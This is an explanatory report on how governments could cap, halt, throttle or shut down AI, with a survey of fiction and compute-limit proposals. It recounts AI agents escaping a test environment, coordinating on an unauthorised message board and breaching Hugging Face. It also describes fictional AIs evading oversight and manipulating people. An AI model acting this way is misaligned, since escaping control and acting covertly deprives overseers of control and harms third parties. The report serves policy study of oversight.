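# Limiting or shutting down machine intelligence by central authority: how it would work and what it would cost

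## What it means to limit or shut down machine intelligence

A government that judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be dangerous can try to restrict it, slow it down or switch it off. An international body could attempt the same across a group of countries or, in principle, the whole world. A central authority here means any single body whose orders bind every AI operator in its territory.

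The systems such an authority might want to stop are also systems that people rely on. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US Congress from California, described a move from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, such as executing financial transactions or controlling transportation systems (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026, published by his office). He offered this as a reason to have an off switch, but it is also a reason for caution in using one. Stopping a model that handles payments also stops the payments, unless a fallback takes over, such as an older system, a simpler tool or a human procedure. Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would have officials consider the risk that a stop disrupts critical infrastructure.

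### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure the total used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Developers train a model by feeding it very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. The resulting file of numbers is the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model, during which chips combine a request with the weights to produce an answer.

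Training a model takes far more computation than using it to produce one answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about two operations per weight for every token the model produces. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data, training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, thirty billion times less. A company with millions of customers still uses a great deal of compute for inference, but one copy of the model can run on a single well-equipped server.

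This is largely why a training run is easier to stop. A large run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually in a data centre with a known owner and a conspicuous electricity supply, and nobody depends on the model yet. Once training ends, people build the model into their work, and the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. At two bytes per number, the invented model above takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it anywhere.

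Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want governments to build the capacity for a coordinated stop. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they argue that if dangerous systems already exist, controls on training lose much of their relevance and the authority has to restrict inference. If the weights have reached the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very hard. They also rate how ready each tool is. They see no technological hurdle to setting limits on training compute or controlling activity at data centres, but they place tools to monitor or restrict consumer computers in their lowest category, for measures that lack even a working prototype.

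Training and inference are harder to separate in practice than these definitions suggest. Developers continue to train a model after the main run, and this post-training shapes much of how it behaves. Barnett and colleagues treat the power to restrict post-training as a separate capacity that an authority may need. They also warn that better algorithms could reduce the compute that dangerous activities require. A limit that looks strict today would then allow more of these activities each year.

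### Cap, halt, throttle and shutdown

A cap is a standing upper limit on how capable AI may become. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for one, as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their bill would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Systems below that threshold would remain legal. It is hard to tell before building a system whether it will cross such a threshold, so most proposals for a cap limit training compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand.

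A halt stops the development of more capable AI and leaves existing systems running. It needs no agreed threshold, because the best models that exist when it begins set the limit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, partially halted its own development in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns a reward for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a group called Irreplaceable, which advocates a much broader halt to all development of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and follows the example of the 1980s nuclear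 freeze campaign.

Throttling a system means reducing its speed, compute, access or abilities without stopping it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department throttled two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Later that month the department lifted the controls and Anthropic brought the models back.

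For users, then, an order to throttle resulted in a shutdown, which is the complete stopping of a running system or of all systems of a kind. The government had asked for less, but Anthropic could not control its product finely enough to carry out the order as written.

A shutdown can also be incomplete at first, even when the operator wants it. In July 2026 OpenAI began shutting down a family of research models after one of them had driven a break-in at another company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down every workload that used the family and had locked down the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference related to the model involved in the break-in. On July 29 it shut down another saved version of the family that staff had only then identified. The company kept the weights in restricted storage,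 so the shutdown was reversible.

A kill switch is the combined technical and legal means of quickly throttling or shutting down machine intelligence. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares it to the industrial safety systems that stop a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a refinery is in one place, while an AI system can run in many.

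### One system, a territory, the planet

An order against one system has to reach only one party, or at most a few. The developer usually knows where the model runs and can cut it off. Removing one model deals with the immediate danger but may do little about the next, because rivals have similar products. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its own agents had shown.

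An order against all systems in a territory has to reach every operator there, including people who downloaded weights without telling anyone. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would apply on this scale, but only to one class of system. Another bill from 2026, the Frontier Act, falls between the two scales. WLRN reports that it would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". That could stop much of one developer's work while its competitors continue.

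No existing body can order a worldwide limit or shutdown, so states would have to agree on one or force it on each other. Feasibility also depends on the kind of limit. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which they consider workable because only a few dozen advanced factories make them and rival states could check that production had stopped. That would slow the growth of AI everywhere but would leave running models alone. A planetary shutdown would have to reach the chips and copies that already exist, which would be a much larger task and far more disruptive. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that, in general, the broader a kill switch's effect, the more collateral damage it may do.

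### Standing limits, emergency orders and a developer's own decision

A cap applies at all times, while an emergency order requires a trigger, the event or finding that permits the authority to act. A cap set in the wrong place does harm gradually, by preventing useful systems or allowing dangerous ones. An emergency order can follow a false alarm, in which something meets the trigger although no serious danger exists, and people then suddenly lose a tool they were using.

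A government may use both in turn. One plan by Barnett and colleagues assumes that world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm. The leaders then respond to the emergency and afterwards build a lasting regime to monitor compute worldwide.

An authority's order to shut down a system differs from a developer's decision to switch off its own product, even though the same people may carry out both in the same way. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the proposed American law, officials would issue the order and the company would carry it out on its own servers. The government would have no switch of its own. The order changes who decides and what happens to a company that disagrees, but it gives the authority no technical ability that the company lacks, as the Commerce Department found in June.

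### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Until 2026, most of this was a matter for theorists and campaigners. It became a practical matter largely because of one incident in which AI agents misbehaved. AI agents are programs that use a model and software tools to pursue a task over many steps without a human directing each one.

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and some safeguards were switched off so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Agents got out, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It did not know whose agent it was,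 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 20 OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it made this public the next day.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to two models. An internal research model, never intended for release, carried out most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a version on sale to the public, played a smaller part. Agents using the two models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

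The count of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of these exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 later took part in the attack. These figures are good estimates but not exact counts. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the investigators' data, and there was so much data that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public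 information from their text.

The breach is debatable evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use, because the agents ran without the protections that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI later tested the same behaviour with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions in place and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, though this is the company's own measurement from one test.

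The breach is stronger evidence about the people in charge. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders took the affected internal service offline on July 5, after an outage, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI could have ended them at any time. The company now concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

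On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system. Their announcement cited both the breach and the June export controls. The bill did not originate with the breach, since the draft on Lieu's office website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. Other members introduced the Frontier Act the same month.

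Congress has passed neither. In September, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax," WLRN reported. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later, AP listed the kill switch among the leading proposals for the next Congress but found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

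Any law to limit or shut down machine intelligence has to settle who decides that a system must stop and how the order reaches the machines that run it. Two harder questions are partly outside lawmakers' control: whether the limit holds in countries that have not adopted it, and what people lose while the system is off.

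## Limits on machine intelligence in fiction

A century and a half before Lieu's bill, novelists were writing about authorities that limit machines. They could follow such a limit from the argument that produced it to the lives of people born under it hundreds of years later. Five of their stories have enough detail to serve as thought experiments about who decides, what the limit covers, how the authority enforces it and what people lose. In a sixth, a machine that the population cannot live without fails, though no authority has ordered a limit.

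### Erewhon's 271 years

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were a kind of evolving life that might one day supplant humans. He used the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a hidden country that has given up modern machinery. In the Project Gutenberg text, the traveller translates the book that led the country to do so, which a professor had written four or five centuries earlier (Butler gives both figures).

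The professor is frightened by how fast machines are changing, and he expects power to pass from people to machines in steps too small to notice. If he is right, there will never be an obvious emergency, and an authority that waits for one before acting will wait too long. He wants the country to destroy its more advanced machines at once, though he admits that they are harmless in themselves.

The professor concedes that humanity would die out in six weeks if every machine and all mechanical knowledge vanished together. He compares even a sudden loss of steam power to doubling the population without adding any food. He therefore proposes destroying every improvement made in the last 300 years and forbidding new ones. He would have preferred to go back another 200 years but accepts 300 as a compromise. A second writer replies that machines are extra limbs, and that a man digging with a spade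 has a longer forearm. By that reasoning, the professor's plan would be a kind of amputation.

The professor wins the argument. The parties then spend several years disputing one type of mangle, a laundry press popular with washerwomen. They rule it dangerous and set a limit of 271 years, just long enough to include it. The limit was supposed to be a proxy for danger, as compute thresholds are in current proposals, but the Erewhonians seem to have judged the mangle first and then picked a number to fit.

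The victors wrecked the complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics. The law treats anyone who invents something new as if they had typhus, and the country punishes illness as a crime. The change caused great misery, and the reaction against it led to a long civil war that reportedly halved the population. During that war the anti-machinists used every modern weapon they had and invented several more. Butler means this as a joke, but any authority that has to impose a limit by force has a reason to exempt its own equipment.

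Even so, the destruction was incomplete. About 200 years before the traveller arrives, after tempers had cooled, scholars tracked down the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done, though they had no wish to use the machines. By the traveller's time, breaches are so rare that officials can be lenient about his watch, which they want for their museum. The limit lasts because hardly anyone in the country wants to break it, and because the neighbouring people have not crossed the mountains for a long time.

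### The ban in *Dune*

Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) thousands of years after a similar revolt, the Butlerian Jihad, whose name many readers take as a reference to Butler. Herbert gives the revolt only as background. He describes two generations of chaos, after which religious leaders added a commandment to scripture against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

A mass movement carried out the revolt without orders from a central authority, and religion made the ban permanent. Enforcement takes little effort because believers watch themselves and each other. The commandment is vague, though. Herbert's characters use plenty of advanced machinery, so somebody has to judge when a device is too much like a mind. Two planets, Ix and Richese, escape the worst of the Jihad and remain famous for their machines.

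In Frank Herbert's 1965 novel Dune, a senior member of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful religious sisterhood, explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people who had machines then enslaved them. The reason for the ban that many people remember, a war between free humans and ruling machines, comes from a 2002 prequel by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson. If the machines' owners were the danger, a ban that exempted the authority's own machines would leave most of the problem in place.

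In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, trained humans replace the banned computers. Mentats do calculation and analysis, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild find safe routes between the stars by seeing slightly into the future. This requires large doses of melange, a drug that comes only from the planet Arrakis, so the empire now depends on one planet instead of on computers. Paul Atreides, the hero, wins the throne partly by threatening to destroy the source of the drug, which would end travel between the stars. In Herbert's later novels, engineers on the planet Ix build machines that can do the navigators' work, and the ban loses much of its force.

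### The Turing police

Of these schemes, the one in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) looks most like modern regulation. AI is legal and companies own it. The Turing Registry, an agency operating under international treaties, tracks every AI, and its officers stop any from growing more intelligent than the rules allow. Each AI also has a built-in means of destruction, which one of the novel's hackers compares to a shotgun wired to the machine's forehead. He expects the Turing police to wipe any AI that starts working out how to make itself smarter.

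The limit fails because an AI finds people to help it. A wealthy family company, Tessier-Ashpool, owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, which would far exceed the limit if they merged. Wintermute wants to merge but cannot do it alone. Through an intermediary, it recruits a team that includes Case, a hacker who cannot work because former employers damaged his nervous system, and it arranges the repair. Three Turing officers discover the plot and go after Case first, arresting him, but Wintermute kills them with machinery it controls. The built-in weapon never fires, and the merger goes ahead.

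In *Neuromancer*, Gibson says little about what people lose under the limit or what the limit was for. Permitted AIs keep working for their owners, and nobody seems to miss the forbidden kind. The merged intelligence causes no visible catastrophe, and when Case asks how things are different, it tells him that they are not. A reader cannot tell whether the Turing police were protecting humanity or guarding against something harmless.

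### The Zones of Thought

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and computer scientist, wrote the fullest treatment of the subject in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, the galaxy is divided into four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought, and the laws of physics in each determine how much intelligence is possible there. In the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic centre, even human thought fails. In the Slow Zone, which contains Earth, people can think normally, but true AI is impossible and no ship can travel faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, where AI works and thousands of civilisations trade and communicate faster than light. Superintelligences called Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend.

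The Zones limit machine intelligence without any need for inspectors. Machines work worse as a ship heads inward, and biological minds are also impaired, but less. A civilisation that wants more intelligence has to move outward, because more hardware or better programming cannot overcome the limit at its current location. The characters do not know whether the Zones are natural or artificial.

Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation near the top of the Beyond, open an ancient archive just inside the Transcend and wake a hostile superintelligence, later known as the Blight. It takes over their laboratory, then Straumli Realm, then other civilisations, and brainwashes their people. It also kills Old One, a Power that had taken an interest in it.

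No government in the Beyond can organise a defence. The civilisations share a communications network full of rumour, on which some people claim that the Blight spreads through humans. Anti-human fanatics act on the claim and destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. They have the wrong species. The Blight can take control of any Skroderider, a member of a plant-like species that trades and travels widely. Even so, some Skroderiders have done nothing wrong and are helping to stop the Blight. Two of them belong to the heroes' crew, and one, Blueshell, dies rescuing a human child.

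One ship had escaped from the laboratory with the Countermeasure, a device that could stop the Blight. It lands on a planet at the bottom edge of the Beyond, whose inhabitants have roughly medieval technology. Pham Nuwen, a man Old One had rebuilt from the wreckage of a spaceship to act as its agent, reaches the planet ahead of the Blight's fleet. He activates the Countermeasure with knowledge that Old One had put into his mind as it died.

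The Countermeasure pushes the boundary of the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years without changing the Blight's software. This leaves the Blight in a region where a mind of its kind cannot exist. The new limit applies to the whole region and shuts down any system that can only run above it. The method avoids most of the difficulties that an authority on Earth would face, because no operator has to obey and it reaches every copy of the Blight inside the region, even hidden ones.

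The same limit applies to everything else in the region. Thousands of civilisations collapse and trillions of people die. The civilisations lose their AI, their starships and their means of calling for help at the same moment, so a world that might have survived the loss of its machines by importing food or engineers cannot do so. Some travellers in the novel are prepared, because the boundary has always shifted a little, and ships that work close to it often carry a slower-than-light engine and cold-sleep equipment for the crew. People who live far from the edge have had no reason to take such precautions.

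An authority that lowers the limit on intelligence over a whole region can stop a dangerous system and spare useful ones only if the dangerous system needs more intelligence to function than they do. In Vinge's plot it does not, so a smaller drop that spared useful systems would not have stopped the Blight. The Blight works through captured populations and a fleet that can follow the heroes to the bottom of the Beyond, so it remains dangerous almost anywhere that ordinary starships and AI still function.

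The case for Pham's decision is that the Blight was already enslaving whole civilisations, had killed a being far more powerful than any of them, and had met nothing else that could stop it. But the people who died had given him no mandate and had no warning. The device also didn't eliminate the Blight completely, and remnants still threaten the survivors in Vinge's sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011). Pham dies when he activates the device, and his companions are stranded in the Slow Zone they have just enlarged.

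Alastair Reynolds's novel *Terminal World* (2010) applies a similar idea to a single planet. Thirty million people live in Spearpoint, a city on a vast artificial spire that crosses several zones, each of which supports a different level of technology. People need regular drug treatment to survive outside their own zone. No government sets the levels, so the characters have to cope with limits that nobody chose or can repeal.

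### Dependence without a fallback

The deaths in Vinge's novel result from dependence, which can be fatal even when no one orders a shutdown. In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), a woman named Vashti lives alone in a small six-sided room. The room has no ventilation or musical instruments, yet the air is fresh and music plays. Almost everyone on Earth lives like this, underground, and one worldwide Machine meets all their needs.

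The authorities have already abolished the nearest thing to a fallback, the respirators people once used to visit the surface, where the air is poisonous to them. They did this after Vashti's son Kuno went outside without permission, and most people approved because they had no wish to go.

People then lose the ability to recognise a breakdown. In a scene in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015), Kuno warns his mother, Vashti, that the Machine is stopping. She laughs, and a friend says she doesn't understand the phrase. They then discuss a fault in the music. Vashti has reported it, and the authorities have referred her to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs. By this stage the repair system is failing too, and no one remembers how to fix it. The Machine finally collapses and kills the people who depend on it, including Vashti and Kuno, though some people on the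 surface survive.

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four supercomputers called Machines run the world economy. The elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, grows worried when they start making small mistakes. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, concludes that the errors are deliberate and that the Machines are quietly weakening people who oppose them. Asimov's Machines act in humanity's interest, and Calvin is content to leave them in charge. If they did not, Byerley would have to rely on figures supplied by the Machines to decide whether to switch them off.

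### Dath ilan

The cheapest time to impose a limit would be before anyone depends on what it forbids. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and colleagues work, has imagined a planet that acts at that stage. He calls it dath ilan and has described it in pieces over several years. A reader gathered many of the relevant passages in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend.)

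The decision starts with the Keepers, whose job is to think about ideas that may be dangerous to spread. Their leader calls the planet's Nine Legislators to a secret meeting, and together they summon its 324 Representatives to a closed emergency session. They ask the Representatives to slow or halt several major technologies, backed by far more electronic surveillance than anybody had considered allowing. They also want about a fifth of the planet's most intelligent people to pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project under maximum security. The Representatives do not hear the full reasoning because there is not yet a way to keep it from spreading.

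In Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan, the public never learns that a limit on machine intelligence exists. In an April Fools' Day confession, Yudkowsky poses as someone from dath ilan who has woken up on Earth. He recalls that computing on his home planet had stalled about ten years before he left, and that nobody there ever discussed advanced machine intelligence. He concludes only after reaching Earth that his planet could have built faster chips and that serious people had decided not to.

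Dath ilan's limits on computing cause no sudden collapse, because nobody there depends on the missing computers. The harms are less visible. People go without whatever faster computing would have given them, live under surveillance, and cannot object to a policy they do not know about. The Keepers influence much more than AI. They trade in the prediction markets, where people bet on the results of proposed policies, and the policies they bet against are mostly not adopted. Keltham, another character from dath ilan, recognises that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilisation this way. He sees no sign of corruption but has no way to check.

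Other writers have tested the premise. In Brennan's *dark ilan*, a man named Vellam confronts a Keeper because the official excuse for hiding the planet's history makes no sense to him. She gives the standard answer, that somebody might otherwise start an independent project to study threats to human survival. In Brennan's version, one in ten of the people at the secret project had worked out the truth about AI for themselves before they arrived. Dath ilan can recruit such people, but a government that could not would have to watch or silence them, and it would have more of them if its schools were better.

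### What fiction can and cannot support

A story can reveal a premise missing from an argument for limiting machine intelligence. The Zones of Thought illustrate why reducing capability across a whole region works poorly if the dangerous system needs no more intelligence than the useful ones. Stories also draw attention to drawbacks that are easy to neglect, such as relying on a single supplier for whatever replaces the machines. Stories can raise questions about a real proposal, but the answers require other evidence. For dependence on AI, that evidence would have to come from what happens when real services fail.

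Stories can't show how likely an outcome is, however many of them there are. Half of Erewhon's people die because Butler chose that outcome, and he could as easily have written a peaceful transition. Novelists also have a reason to write about trouble, since a limit that works smoothly for 500 years gives them little to write about. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating films and novels as recorded cases in a 2007 essay on what he called generalisation from fictional evidence.

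Fiction can distort what officials look for. Fictional machines usually fight long wars against humanity out of hatred or ambition. Some scholars expect that a real attempt by an advanced AI to take control would succeed or fail quickly and would be a by-product of goals unrelated to hatred of people. An authority that relied on films to decide when to intervene might wait for a declaration of war before acting.

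Fiction is also a poor guide to feasibility, because an author can assume the hardest part is solved. Vinge changes the laws of physics, but a real authority would have to work through chips, data centres and the people who run them. Yudkowsky assumes that dath ilan can keep a secret for generations and that it will probably succeed. Its prediction markets give a 97 percent chance that people preserved by freezing will one day live again, and *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* reports that he has confirmed this means the planet would solve alignment in 97 percent of possible worlds. Yudkowsky chose that figure for the story, so it is not evidence that a real attempt would succeed.

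## Limits on computing power: standing caps and temporary cuts

Real regulators have no instrument for measuring how intelligent an AI is becoming, unlike the Turing police in *Neuromancer*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting compute, because inspectors can check it before a training run begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limits on what a trained system can do, but by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, someone may already have copied the weights.

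Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a system is. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, proposes his own limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all mental tasks.) He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A limit on compute alone could miss an expert virology system, which he would put under extra scrutiny even if it could do nothing else.

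### Why chips are easier to control than software

Weights are easy to copy, but advanced AI chips are expensive and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three of its plants can make the most common type. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

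Larger clusters of chips are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A compute limit is therefore easiest to enforce while dangerous AI still requires enormous projects.

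*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and similarly finds that states could check compliance with many AI agreements without speculative new technology, although some would require major investment in monitoring equipment.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed plan for a compute limit. Their plan calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would use a cap to halt the training of more capable general models.

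No training run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would not. For a run that needed permission, the developer would have to show the coalition's technical body all the training code and data, estimate the total compute and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The technical body could then pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

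The ban's limit is below the amount of computation used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model described earlier would take twice that. The authors set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required navies to scrap dozens of existing warships.

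By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have public weights, so the proposal assumes that people will go on using them. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of such models, which would allow small adjustments but prevent large improvements.

Governments would also have to register and monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast connection or work together on a task. Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely.

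The registration limit of 16 H100s fits the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone who stayed just within the limit could do small training runs in private but would need about two years to complete one that broke the ban. Secretly linking several such clusters would be faster, which is one reason the agreement also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

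In the monitored facilities, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slower cables could leave a data centre able to serve customers but unable to train a large model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Whether existing AI remains available, as promised, therefore depends on how well the checks work.

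The research limits cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips and ways to make them. A division of the technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing.

People could still legally use existing chatbots, train small models and research specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could let developers of self-driving cars or medical tools exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as the coalition tracked them. The paper considers destroying existing chips, which would give other countries more time to react if one of them broke the agreement, but concludes that this is not clearly worth losing everything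 else the chips can do.

### Aguirre's limits on training and inference

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher. It allows up to 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into an AI model's output, which was more than any developer had used to train a model when he wrote. He would also limit a running system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

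The speed limit is the main difference in design. A model can achieve more without further training by running faster or in many linked copies. MIRI's draft has no such general limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive, and they judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to treat inference as safe, since the agents did the damage after training, though hacking a company is a different ability from advancing AI research.

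Aguirre's speed limit would not have stopped those agents either. He estimates that about 1,000 H100s doing inference reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so his limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them. The hypothetical model from earlier needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a linked system of its copies could produce 500 million tokens per second before reaching the limit, far more than 1,200 agents would probably need. Aguirre chose these numbers to prevent a runaway superintelligence and left lesser dangers to other rules.

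He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AGI capable of serious disruption. To prevent such AGI, he relies on safety regulation and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Liability would be strictest for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous.

Aguirre would enforce the caps through security features in the chips. A chip could hold a licence for a fixed amount of training or inference and stop when the licence ran out. If each licence covered only a little work, whoever issued the licences could switch off a model by declining to renew them. Several authorities could share this power if they had to approve each renewal jointly.

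### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would use similar technology for a temporary emergency cut rather than a standing cap. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says he would start with legal liability. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would support the ability to reduce available compute worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

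Manufacturers would build a secure component into every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received new digital signatures each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one of these bodies could therefore stop every covered chip by refusing to sign.

The signatures would be the same for all chips, so the three bodies could not authorise one device without authorising the rest. Buterin wants this because he thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments normally exempt their own forces from safety laws. Shared signatures would make such an exemption technically difficult. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets monitoring be less intrusive at military and intelligence facilities, partly to make the agreement easier to accept.

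Under Buterin's design, a 90 percent cut in computing power would be closer to a shutdown of AI in data centres than to a slowdown of every service to a tenth of its normal speed. The covered chips would all stop, and the remaining compute would be mostly in consumer devices, which he deliberately leaves alone. Someone who runs a model on a laptop might notice nothing, while a hospital that rents one from a cloud company would lose it for a year or more unless it had a fallback.

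The scheme also needs chips that do not yet exist in large numbers. *d/acc* describes the component as a feature of new hardware, so older chips would keep running without signatures until their owners replaced them. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, though they think governments that already tracked their chips could have old ones modified in one to two years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise discusses chip licensing as a future option for governments if the risks warrant it. Buterin's switch would probably not be ready for an emergency in the next year or two.

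Buterin repeated the proposal in December 2025, after Senator Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data Centres* (Basu, 2025) reports that Buterin argued for building a "pause button" that could cut compute by the same 90 to 99 percent, rather than slowing AI immediately. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on construction (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office). This slows the growth of compute from the day it begins but leaves existing data centres running in an emergency.

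### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Barnett and colleagues warned that better algorithms weaken a fixed limit every year, an objection that applies to all these plans. Buterin himself raises a version of it when he criticises SB 1047, a failed California bill, for defining the most powerful models partly by training cost. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million.

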